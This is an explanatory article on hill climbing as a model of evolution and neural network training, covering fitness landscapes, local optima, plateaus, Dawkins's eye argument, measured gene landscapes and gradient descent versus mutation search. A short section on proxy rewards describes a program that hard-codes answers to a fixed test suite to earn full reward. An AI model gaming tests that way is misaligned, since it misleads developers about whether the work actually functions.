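# Hill climbing as a model of neural network training: small steps, local optima, plateaus and unintended solutions

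## Fitness landscapes, hill climbing and how neural networks are trained

Hill climbing is a search method that starts from a candidate solution, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats until no small change helps. Since the 1930s, biologists have described natural selection as a similar climb, on a landscape where height represents fitness. Richard Dawkins popularised this picture as Mount Improbable, a mountain with a sheer cliff on one side and a gentle slope to the summit on the other. Computer scientists use the same picture for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve a score, and nobody writes the finished solution by hand. People disagree about how much of the biological picture applies to neural networks.

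### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in two papers in 1931 and 1932. According to *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008), he drew it because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures. Even at a low estimate of about a thousand genes, the possible gene combinations far outnumbered the particles in the universe, so a population occupies only a minute part of the field of possibilities. Wright wanted to know how evolution gets from one part of that field to another.

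A fitness landscape gives every possible design a height, its fitness, and places similar designs close together. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, define it as a function that assigns a number to each genetic sequence, where two sequences are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Wright expected such a landscape to be rugged, with many separate peaks. In that case, he wrote, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie across "valleys" of worse designs, which selection keeps the species from crossing. Wright proposed that a species often splits into small local groups, whose genetic makeup chance can shift more easily. Occasionally a group drifts to the foot of a higher peak, climbs it, and spreads its genes by migration. Pigliucci notes that more than seventy years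 later biologists had still not settled how likely this is.

Wright's drawing misleads because it flattens a space of many dimensions into a two-dimensional contour map. His most complex diagram showed 32 gene combinations, each one step away from five others, and he admitted that even this small field needs five dimensions, plus a sixth for fitness. A real species would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci objects that no one can arrange genotypes on a sheet of paper so that each is surrounded by its genetic neighbours, which leaves the hills on the map without a clear meaning. The objection does not undermine Wright's worry, which requires only a list of designs, their heights, and a rule for which designs are neighbours.

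### The hill-climbing procedure

In January 1961, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described hill climbing as a technique for machines in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a black box with several adjustable inputs and one output to maximise, where no formula describes what happens inside. The obvious approach is to test small changes around the current setting, move in the direction of steepest ascent, and repeat until the output stops improving. For a landscape of separate designs, the procedure is as follows.

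1. Pick a starting design and measure its score.
2. List its neighbours, meaning every design that one small change can produce.
3. Look for a neighbour with a higher score.
4. If there is one, move to it and return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

Step 3 can be done in different ways. A steepest-ascent search measures all the neighbours and takes the best. A search can use less computation by trying neighbours in random order and taking the first that improves on the current design. Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini (2012) compared the two rules in *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* and found that the choice affects where a search ends up. A landscape small enough to write out in full can show why.

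### A landscape of eight designs

Suppose a design consists of three bits, each 0 or 1, and a small change flips one bit. There are then eight designs, each with three neighbours.

| Design | Height | Better neighbours | Steepest ascent ends at | Chance that random improvement ends at 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 001, 010 | 001 | 1/2 |
| 001 | 3 | none | 001 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 110 | 111 | 1 |
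| 100 | 0 | 000, 101, 110 | 111 | 2/3 |
| 011 | 1 | 001, 010, 111 | 111 | 2/3 |
| 101 | 1 | 001, 111 | 111 | 1/2 |
| 110 | 4 | 111 | 111 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | none | 111 | 1 |

Suppose the search starts at 000, which has height 1. Its neighbours are 001 at height 3, 010 at height 2 and 100 at height 0. Steepest ascent moves to 001. From there the three possible flips lead to 000, 011 and 101, all of height 1, so the search stops at height 3, although the best design, 111, has height 5. Random improvement is equally likely to choose 001 or 010. If it picks 001, it stops there too. If it picks 010, the only improving flip leads to 110 at height 4, and the only improving flip from there leads to 111. So it reaches the best design half the time, when its first step is the smaller improvement.

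The design 001 is a local optimum, or local peak, because no small change improves it, though a better design exists further away. The designs of height 1 around it form a valley, a stretch of worse designs between two peaks. Every route from 001 to 111 goes down to height 1 before it rises.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at the same peak. Under steepest ascent, the basin of 001 contains just 000 and 001, and the other six designs belong to the basin of 111. Under random improvement, searches from four of the eight designs can end at either peak. This helps a search that starts from 000, but over all eight starting points random improvement reaches 111 two times in three, against three in four for steepest ascent. Ochoa and colleagues found that the basin of the highest peak was also slightly smaller under random improvement in much larger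 artificial landscapes. Random improvement also needed fewer measurements per run, so a searcher could do more runs with the same number of measurements.

Local peaks arise because the effect of changing one bit depends on the other bits. Flipping the last bit from 0 to 1 raises the height of 000 from 1 to 3, but it lowers the height of 010 from 2 to 1. If each bit added a fixed amount regardless of the others, there would be a single peak and every climb would reach it. Ochoa and colleagues counted the peaks in landscapes of 16 bits, which contain 65,536 designs, while varying how many other bits influence each bit's contribution. The average number of peaks rose from 33 when two other bits influenced each bit to 3,868 when all fifteen did. But taller peaks tended to have larger basins, so a climb from a random start does better than the number of peaks would suggest.

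Whether a point is a local optimum also depends on which changes count as small. A search that could flip two bits at once would go straight from 001 to 111, so 001 would no longer be a local optimum.

### Plateaus and saddle points

Minsky accepted that local peaks could trap a search, but he thought that finding any significant peak was a more basic problem for very difficult tasks. In many such tasks, a small change either doesn't affect the score or changes it greatly. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. The more common word is plateau, a region where small changes barely alter the score, so there is little or no slope to follow.

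The three-bit landscape becomes a plateau if every design except 111 has height 1. From 000, none of the three possible flips changes the score. A search that moves only when the score improves stops at once, while one that accepts ties wanders until it reaches a neighbour of 111. This is quick with three bits but would take impractically long with three hundred bits and a single good design, even though the landscape has no valleys.

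A saddle point has no slope either, but some directions from it lead up and others lead down, as at the top of a mountain pass. The simplest example is a surface whose height is y² − x². The ground is level at the centre, where x and y are both zero, but a step in either direction along y goes up and a step in either direction along x goes down. A climber there can still go up, but the slope at that point doesn't show which way. Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, used this to object to Wright in a 1931 letter. According to Krug and Oros, Fisher speculated that most level points in a space of many dimensions are saddles, so true peaks should be very rare. Biologists still argue about how far intuitions from low-dimensional drawings have misled them.

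### Loss and gradient descent

Neural network training usually tries to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Because lower is better, the fitness landscape is upside down. A local peak becomes a local minimum, the bottom of a pit, and a valley between two peaks becomes a ridge between two pits. Reducing the loss still counts as climbing if "up" means better.

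Gradient descent is training that computes the slope of the loss in every weight at once and moves all the weights a small step downhill. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, write the update as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights after t steps and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the step go downhill.

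A simple network might have a single weight w, which multiplies its input, and one training example with an input of 1 and a correct output of 3. Maleknia and Sato use half the average squared error as the loss, which here is ½(w − 3)², and its slope is w − 3. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the slope is −3 and the first update moves w to 1.5. The next two updates move it to 2.25 and 2.625. The loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125, then to about 0.28 and 0.07. The steps shrink because the slope shrinks. This slows training on a plateau, where the slope is near zero and so each step is too, however far away the bottom is.

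The update also does not check whether the loss fell. With a learning rate of 2.5, the first step would land at w = 7.5, where the loss is about 10, more than twice its starting value. Hill climbing as Minsky and Wright pictured it would have rejected that step. Gradient descent relies on steps small enough that the slope still accurately predicts how the loss will change.

A network's loss surface has fewer kinds of level point than a general surface. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the loss has no local maximum except where it is locally constant, which leaves local minima and saddle points. A plateau can consist of minima, saddles or a mixture, and a long flat stretch in a training curve looks much the same whether or not there is a way down from it.

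### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that point is −log p. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, about 0.69 for one half, and zero for certainty. Even a small rise in the probability of the right token lowers the loss a little. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the whole collection of text. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, and the collections can be enormous. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

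Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that it does not ensure that the model follows a user's instructions. Developers therefore usually train the model further on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own behaviour and receives a number, the reward, for how good that behaviour was. The network is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that rewards can come from human preferences or from automatic checks. When people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second network on human preferences and use its output as the reward. They usually train the policy with policy gradient methods, which weight each update by the reward so that highly rewarded answers become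 more likely. The height of the landscape is now the average reward that the policy earns.

### Reward and intended target

The reward measured during training can differ from the intended target, which is what the designer wants the system to do. Suppose a developer wants a model to write working programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a fixed set of tests. A program that contains only the expected answers to those tests earns the full reward but is useless for anything else. A score that stands in for the intended target in this way is called a proxy reward, and a search can maximize it without reaching the intended target.

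Even without rewards, there is a milder gap between what training optimizes and what developers want. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes how a network able to represent any function would reach the lowest possible pretraining loss. It would give each token a probability equal to the frequency with which that token followed the preceding text in the training data. Since most long passages occur only once, the network would mostly recite them, whereas developers want a model that can handle text it has not seen. Maleknia and Sato proved something similar for small networks trained on noisy data. With probability one, the loss has a nonzero slope at every setting of the weights that reproduces the true pattern. Gradient descent that reached such a setting would keep moving, because fitting the noise lowers the loss further.

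Several disagreements about neural networks depend on how closely training resembles hill climbing. One is whether training climbs in the same way as evolution, given that natural selection tries out variants and keeps the successful ones, while gradient descent computes a direction without trying the alternatives. Another is whether the climb gets stuck, on Wright's peaks or Minsky's flat ground, or whether a network with billions of weights nearly always has some way up, as Fisher's argument would suggest. A third is whether the highest point is what the designer wanted. Wright had no need to ask this about evolution, since natural selection has no designer whose wishes could differ from fitness, but a trained network can score well on its objective without doing what its designer intended.

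## Dawkins's case for small steps, and whether local peaks trap evolution

Dawkins used Mount Improbable to answer an old objection to natural selection, that chance could never assemble an organ as intricate as the eye. He agreed that chance could not do this in one step. In *Growing up in the universe* (1991), his Christmas lectures at the Royal Institution, he compared such a step to jumping from the foot of the mountain to the summit. He compared evolution to a slow climb round the other side, in which no single step needs much luck.

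In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet* to show how much faster small steps can reach a target than random typing. The line is 28 characters long, counting spaces. With 27 possible characters in each position, there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings, so a program that typed whole lines at random would in practice never produce the right one. Dawkins then wrote a program that copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target, and repeated the process. It reached the line in 43 generations. He warned that the example misleads in one respect, because the program compares every copy with a finished phrase and evolution has no such target. But the program is faster because it keeps partial successes, which evolution also does. Someone who guesses one character at a time at random, and learns immediately when a guess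 is right, needs about 27 guesses per character, or 756 for the whole line.

The argument requires every step to be an improvement in itself, because selection cannot keep a change for what it will make possible later. In chapter 5 of *Climbing Mount Improbable* (1996), Dawkins tries to show that the eye meets this condition. He starts with the light-sensitive cell, which catches photons (particles of light) in stacked layers of pigmented membrane. Many photons pass through any one layer. The human cell in his illustration has 91 layers, which catch slightly more light than 90 would, and 90 catch slightly more than 89, and so on down to one, which is better than none. There would be a cliff if 46 layers worked well and 45 did nothing, but neither common sense nor the evidence suggests that.

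The shape of the eye can improve just as gradually. A flat sheet of light-sensitive cells lets an animal detect a shadow falling on it. If the sheet bends into a cup, light from different directions falls on different cells, and a deeper cup separates the directions better. If the rim of the cup closes in, the opening becomes a pinhole, which forms an image. Living animals have eyes at many points along this series. Limpets and flatworms have cups, and *Nautilus*, a distant relative of the octopus, has a pinhole. Although these animals are not the ancestors of animals with better eyes, they show that simple eyes are useful. This matters because, as Dawkins puts it, "no animal ever made a living by being an intermediate stage". He also cites an estimate that eyes evolved independently at least forty times, and probably more than sixty, which suggests that evolving an eye doesn't require rare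 luck.

### The eye in 1,829 steps

The biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long such a climb might take in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), and Dawkins made their answer famous. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. They laid out stages in which the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and part of the transparent filling becomes denser until it works as a lens. The last stage is a focused camera eye like that of a fish. Optical calculations showed that each stage could resolve finer detail than the one before.

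Nilsson and Pelger split the series into changes of 1% in a length, a width or a density, and counted 1,829 of them. Such changes compound like interest:

1.01¹⁸²⁹ ≈ 80 million

Nilsson and Pelger got the figure of 80 million by multiplying together the changes in many parts of the eye, as though they had all come one after another. It does not mean that any part became 80 million times larger.

To turn the total into time, they needed to know how far selection moves a trait in one generation. A standard formula from the genetics of breeding gives the relative change as h² × i × V. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The strength of selection is i, and V is the spread of the trait in the population relative to its average. Nilsson and Pelger chose low values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00005, or 0.005% per generation.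 The number of generations, n, then has to satisfy

1.00005ⁿ ≈ 80 million

which gives about 364,000. At one generation a year, the eye would take less than half a million years. Even at a tenth of that rate it would take under four million, and animals have had eyes for more than 500 million.

Nilsson and Pelger's work was a calculation, although people often describe it as a computer simulation of evolving eyes. They chose the route themselves, and no virtual animals mutated or competed along it. Their result supports the point Dawkins most needs, that a smooth path exists from a light-sensitive patch to a camera eye and that weak selection could follow it quickly. It does not show that a population would find the path unaided. The calculation also starts from working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nerves and brain an animal needs to use a sharper image. Nilsson and Pelger accepted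 that eyes cannot evolve on their own, and they did not present their figure as the time real eyes took to evolve.

### Where Dawkins thinks the climb stops

Dawkins's Mount Improbable has many peaks, and he treats the nine basic designs of eye that zoologists recognise as nine of them. A sheet of light-sensitive cells that bends inwards becomes a cup and eventually a camera eye. One that bulges outwards can become the compound eye of an insect, which has many small units pointing in different directions. An insect might see better with camera eyes, but a lineage that has gone some way up one slope would have to come down before it could climb the other. Dawkins rules that out because a species cannot get worse for a while in order to get better later.

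Dawkins's best-known example of a possible local peak is the vertebrate retina. In a human eye, the light-sensitive cells face away from the light, which must pass through their nerve fibres to reach them. The fibres leave the eye through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Squids evolved their camera eyes separately, and their fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins guessed, without measurements of the intermediate animals, that a route from one arrangement to the other might exist, but that animals partway along it would have seen worse than their parents did. In *Climbing Mount Improbable*, he adds that the backward retina is not as bad a design as it looks, so if it is a local peak, it is a fairly high one.

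Engineers can cross valleys that stop natural selection. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins imagined designers who had to turn a propeller engine into a jet engine by changing one part at a time, down to the nuts and bolts. Each version would have to fly better than the one before. He doubted that an aeroplane built this way would ever leave the ground. The engineers who designed the first real jet engines could start from scratch.

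Wright had the same worry about rugged landscapes. Dawkins's examples show that selection can reach some impressive peaks, but they cannot show how often it stops on poor ones.

### Fodor's objection and Morgan's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different doubt when he reviewed *Climbing Mount Improbable* in the *London Review of Books* in April 1996. He accepted that small steps could have built an eye, but pointed out that evolution need not have taken that route. He also questioned how much selection contributes. Hill climbing needs a source of random variants and a filter that chooses among them. If "hidden constraints" determine which variants arise, the filter may do little more than refine the result.

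Fodor's main example was language. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had proposed that babies babble at random and that other people reward the sounds that resemble speech. But children's mistakes are not random. A child learning English may say "Who Mummy love?" but does not say "love Mummy who?", so adults never have to correct that word order. Fodor followed the linguist Noam Chomsky in concluding that something in the child rules it out beforehand. He thought constraints might matter especially in the evolution of minds, because nobody knew whether a gradual change in the brain would gradually change what an animal can think.

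The writer Elaine Morgan replied in the *London Review of Books* the following month. She compared the inborn mechanism that helps children learn language with the one that helps a spider spin its web. She argued that calling such a mechanism a constraint rather than an adaptation was arbitrary and left its origin unexplained. Darwinists, she added, had never denied that some forms are impossible, such as an insect a yard long. She also complained that critics like Fodor had not proposed a credible alternative.

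Morgan is right that an elaborate constraint needs an origin of its own, and selection is the obvious candidate. But a weaker version of Fodor's point, that common variants can spread instead of fitter ones that rarely arise, has since gained support. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, describes simulations with RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines how it folds. A great many sequences fold into the same few shapes, and most shapes come from only a few sequences. Simulated populations discovered the common shapes orders of magnitude sooner than the rare ones, and sometimes settled on a common shape when a fitter, rarer one was within reach. The review also covers a comparison of natural RNA molecules with randomly chosen sequences. Their structures had similar statistics, so selection can't explain the pattern they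 share.

Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, varied the constraint. RNA folds because some of its four letters pair up, and there are ten possible rules for which letters pair. For each rule, they computed the shapes of all 4¹² (about 17 million) sequences of 12 letters, gave the shapes random fitness values, and simulated populations climbing the resulting landscapes. Under the rule that most natural RNA follows, more than 80% of populations found the highest peak, which put that rule among the best three. The landscapes were computed for very short molecules, but the results show how much a climb can depend on what a mutation can produce. A similar question arises when developers use rewards to train a language model that already favours some answers over others.

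### Measuring the peaks in a bacterial gene

For most of the twentieth century, biologists could only study Wright's peaks on invented landscapes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a large real one. They edited nine letters of an *E. coli* gene into nearly every possible combination. The gene encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. With four possible letters in each position, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 versions, and they obtained fitness values for 261,382. They measured fitness by growing the bacteria together in a low dose of trimethoprim and using DNA sequencing to see which versions became more common.

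About 93% of the versions did not produce a working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues removed the broken versions that were more than one letter away from any working one, then analysed the largest remaining connected group, which contains 135,178 versions. They found 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the ordinary gene. They classed 74 as high peaks, which gave the bacteria at least a hundred times the ordinary resistance to the antibiotic.

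Papkou and colleagues simulated a million climbs from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak, after between five and six mutations on average. If peaks trapped populations in the way Wright feared, most climbs would have ended on one of the 408 low ones. These simulations treated the population as a single climber that makes one change at a time. When the researchers simulated whole populations, in which several mutants can compete at once, 73.1% reached a high peak.

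Low peaks trapped few climbers because few routes led to them. The typical low peak had uphill routes from only 28 versions of the gene, while the typical high peak had uphill routes from 69% of all versions. Almost half of all versions had an uphill route to every one of the 74 high peaks. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at the same position in the enzyme. Of the climbs that ended on a high peak, 78% began by acquiring one of these two amino acids.

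Chance had a large effect on which high peak a climb reached. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 climbs from each of 1,000 starting versions, and climbs from the same start ended on about 30 different high peaks on average. But from about a fifth of the starting versions, none of the 1,000 climbs reached a high peak. Even on this favourable landscape, selection alone is very unlikely to take a population from some starting points to a high peak.

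### Other genes give other answers

One stretch of nine letters cannot show what landscapes are usually like. In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, Li and Zhang (2025) reran the climbs on all 261,382 measured versions of the gene, including the broken ones that the earlier analysis had left out. This larger landscape has 4,055 peaks, and 69.1% of climbs ended on the highest 14% of them. They chose 14% to match the earlier analysis, which had counted 74 of its 514 peaks as high. They then tried five more landscapes that other laboratories had measured for different genes and proteins. Across all six, the share of climbs ending on the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%.

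Papkou and colleagues had suggested that climbs do well because higher peaks have larger basins. Li and Zhang found that link in all six landscapes, so it cannot explain why some landscapes are so much harder to climb than others. The link was strongest in the landscape with the lowest success rate, that of a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone.

Li and Zhang also found an error in Papkou and colleagues' calculation that the bacterial gene's landscape has about as many peaks as one with completely random heights. The measured landscape had only 8.7% as many peaks as landscapes made by shuffling the fitness values among all 135,178 versions of the gene, and 34.6% as many as landscapes made by shuffling them among the working versions only. It is therefore much less rugged than a random landscape, and the high success rate on it is about what one would expect for its size and ruggedness.

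Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, measured three landscapes that do look close to random. The regulators, CRP, Fis and IHF, are proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA and control nearby genes. For each protein, the researchers varied eight letters in the DNA it attaches to and measured how strongly it controlled a test gene. After they discarded unreliable data, each landscape had between about 32,000 and 43,000 sequences. Each had more than 2,000 peaks, roughly as many as when the researchers shuffled the heights among the sequences. Depending on the protein, between 10% and 15% of simulated climbs reached a high peak, meaning one that gave stronger control than a natural sequence known to work well.

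The table sets these results side by side. The row for random heights comes from artificial landscapes that Li and Zhang generated.

| Landscape | Number of peaks | Share of peaks that count as high | Share of climbs that end on a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic target gene, largest connected group | 514 | 14% | 76.5% |
| Antibiotic target gene, all measured versions | 4,055 | 14% | 69.1% |
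| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 75 | 14% | 32.4% |
| Random heights | varies | 14% | about 25% |
| Control DNA for CRP | 2,154 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Control DNA for Fis | 2,312 | 7.4% | 15% |
| Control DNA for IHF | 2,453 | 8.1% | 13% |

The last three rows use a stricter standard than the others, so their low success rates partly reflect how few peaks count as high. Climbs still reached high peaks almost three times as often as they did when Westmann and colleagues shuffled the heights. The measurements may also exaggerate the number of peaks. Li and Zhang note that random errors make a landscape look more rugged than it is. Missing data can also add false peaks, because a sequence looks like a peak if its only better neighbour wasn't measured. The three landscapes lack measurements for between a third and a half of their sequences.

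On this evidence, real landscapes trap many climbs on poor peaks, and the proportion varies greatly from one gene to another. Biologists do not yet have a simple way to predict that proportion. Li and Zhang emphasise ruggedness. When they built artificial landscapes from a smooth slope plus random noise, adding more noise cut the share of climbs that ended on the highest 14% of peaks from 96.3% to 26.4%. Srivastava and colleagues reply that ruggedness is a poor guide when the landscapes are of different kinds. Some model landscapes, in which each gene interacts with only a few others, have fewer peaks than random landscapes. But as the number of genes grows, uphill routes between distant designs in these landscapes almost always disappear, because certain pairs of genes block the way regardless of the other genes.

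A climber may also miss a peak that it could have reached by an uphill route. When heights are random, sequences are long and each position can hold any of four letters, the average peak has uphill routes from about 53% of all designs. Yet in the random landscapes that Li and Zhang tested, only about a quarter of climbs end on the highest 14% of peaks. Many routes from the same start lead to lower peaks, and a climber that takes any improvement it finds cannot tell which routes those are.

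### Ways off a peak

Most of these simulations allow only uphill steps, but real populations can also move downhill. As Wright proposed, chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation through a small population. When Westmann and colleagues simulated populations of only 100 individuals, the share that reached a high peak rose to between 18% and 21%. Large populations can cross a valley between peaks without the population as a whole going downhill, through a process Srivastava and colleagues describe as stochastic tunnelling. A few individuals carry a mutation that makes them less fit than the rest. Before their line dies out, one of their descendants acquires a further mutation that makes it fitter than anyone on the old peak, and its offspring take over.

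Sexual reproduction helps a population climb by combining useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Once most of the population is on a peak, though, it can hinder further progress. The few individuals with a promising new combination of genes mostly mate with ordinary ones, and mixing the genes breaks up the combination.

Every measured landscape is a small piece of a much larger one, so a gene version that is a peak when only nine letters can change may have a better neighbour when thousands can. This is close to Fisher's objection to Wright. But Li and Zhang point out that when a great many letters can change, the harder problem may be finding the rare improvement among many equally fit variants. Srivastava and colleagues give an example from the landscape of biomorphs, the branching figures that Dawkins invented for *The Blind Watchmaker*. About 68% of simulated climbs ended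 on a local peak, and the other 32% were still moving across flat ground after a million steps. Populations may also pause for a long time near saddle points.

### A single peak that takes too long to reach

Wright assumed that a population would at least reach the nearest peak. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev has questioned this, because a climb can go up at every step and still take too many steps to finish in practice. A three-bit landscape shows how this can happen. Suppose the eight designs have these heights.

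| Design | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each design in the list differs from the next by one bit, so every design except 100 has a better neighbour, and 100 is the only peak. It is also a neighbour of 000, so steepest ascent gets from 000 to the top in one step. But a climber that always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight designs. Each extra bit doubles the length of this path. With 120 bits, the peak would still be one flip away from the start, but this climber would take about 10³⁶ steps to reach it.

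That climber chooses its steps poorly, and a better rule solves the problem. Other landscapes are hard to climb even with more sensible rules. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, adapted a theorem from computer science to show that on some single-peaked landscapes, a climber that picks improvements at random needs an average number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. Every starting point has an uphill route with fewer steps than there are genes, but the random climber keeps missing these short routes.

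According to Srivastava and colleagues, in 2019 Kaznatcheev described single-peaked landscapes on which steepest ascent also takes far too long to reach the peak. In one of his examples, with only 120 genes, a population that completed one improvement every second would need more time than has passed since the Big Bang.

In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built landscapes where the length of every uphill path from a particular starting design grows exponentially with the number of bits. The landscapes are simple in that each bit interacts with only a few others, and the bits can be arranged in a sequence of overlapping groups of at most four that covers all the interactions. The difficulty comes from requiring every step to be small and uphill, because algorithms that can work through the groups in order, without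 improving the score at every step, can find the best design quickly.

Kaznatcheev also shows that, if a widely held assumption in computer science is correct, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak on every landscape in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on two other genes. This includes processes that are not limited to uphill steps, such as those with sex, large mutations or random drift.

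All these results are about the worst case. Kaznatcheev and Volgering designed their landscapes to be hard, with some effects on fitness that double in size from one group of bits to the next. In a long chain, the smallest effects would be so much weaker than the largest that a real population might not respond to them. Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, and that the models greatly simplify evolution. The measured landscapes cover only a handful of positions, and simulated climbs on them usually end within a few steps, so they are too small to show whether very long paths occur in nature.

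If hard landscapes exist in nature, they count more against the assumption that species usually sit on peaks than against Dawkins. A University of Oxford news item on the 2019 paper compares such a landscape to a mountain that has turned into a maze, and describes the difficulty as a reason evolution can be open-ended. A population that cannot reach the top in any reasonable time can keep improving indefinitely. Dawkins's account of the eye requires improvement at every step, but it does not require the climb to end.

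## Whether gradient descent climbs the way natural selection does

When the changes are small enough, gradient descent and natural selection take the same path on average, even though gradient descent calculates a direction and natural selection tries out variants. The steps in real training are often too large for that result to apply.

### Random changes that follow the slope

Hill climbing by random mutation changes a network's weights without using the gradient. Each step adds random noise to every weight, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and keeps the changed network only if its loss is lower.

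If σ is small, the loss surface around the current weights is almost a flat ramp, so only the part of the mutation that points along the gradient changes the loss. Call that part σu. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whichever way the gradient points. The change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ σ u |∇L|

where |∇L| is the steepness of the slope. The loss falls when u is negative, which happens half the time. The other mutations fail and count as steps of length zero. The average movement along the gradient is therefore

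σ ∫ u φ(u) du, taken over negative u, = −σ/√(2π) ≈ −0.4σ

where φ is the bell curve and the minus sign means downhill. The parts of a mutation at right angles to the gradient make no difference to whether it survives. They are equally likely to point either way, so they average to zero. That leaves a step of about 0.4σ straight down the gradient.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved and tested this result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. The average step is the same length on steep and gentle slopes, because selection depends only on whether the loss fell, not by how much. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. Whitelam and colleagues reproduced this too, by sometimes accepting mutations that raise the loss, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the increase grows. The average step is then proportional to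 the gradient.

For the tests, they trained small networks to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and many times by mutation. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 mutation runs had almost the same weights as the network that gradient descent produced, with the individual runs' weights scattered around those values. With larger mutations, the average no longer matched. The proof covers a single network that mutates repeatedly, but not populations whose members interact or mutations that change a network's layout.

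Biologists have a similar equation for whole populations, known as Lande's equation or the multivariate breeder's equation. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, writes it as

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in the population, such as height and weight, and W̄ is its mean fitness. G is a table of how much inherited variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. The average traits move up the slope of log fitness, but G shifts their direction towards traits with more inherited variation. Plain gradient descent has no counterpart to G, but the methods used to train most language models do, because they rescale the slope separately for each weight.

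### What blind search costs

A mutation moves the weights much further than the average step suggests. In a network with a million weights, a mutation is about 1,000σ long, but the average progress down the gradient is only 0.4σ. The rest of the movement is sideways. Sideways movement averages out across many runs, but it still affects each run, and it raises the loss on a surface that curves upwards. In classical results on simple landscapes, progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of weights, which would rule out random mutation for large networks.

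Whitelam returned to the problem in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026) and argued that the shape of the surface matters more than the number of weights. The relevant quantity is the Hessian, H, the matrix of curvatures, which records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. A surface with N weights has N main curvatures, one for each of N directions at right angles. Their sum is the trace, tr H, and the largest is λ_max. The average change in the loss from one mutation is about

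−0.4σ|∇L| + ¼σ² tr H

The first term is the progress and the second is the damage from curvature. Very small mutations make little progress and very large ones do too much damage. At the best size in between, the search lowers the loss by |∇L|²/(2π tr H) per step. Gradient descent can lower it by roughly |∇L|²/λ_max, because only the sharpest direction limits its step. Dividing one by the other gives

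slowdown ≈ 2π × tr H / λ_max

The ratio tr H / λ_max, called the effective rank of the Hessian, is roughly the number of directions that curve as sharply as the sharpest one. If every direction curves equally, the effective rank is N and the classical pessimistic view is correct. In neural networks, a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. Measurements of several networks suggest that the k-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a between 0.8 and 1.3. Whitelam's formula then gives these slowdowns.

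| How curvature falls off | Slowdown with a million weights | Slowdown with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| a = 0.8 | 470 | 1,950 |
| a = 1 | 90 | 130 |
| a = 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

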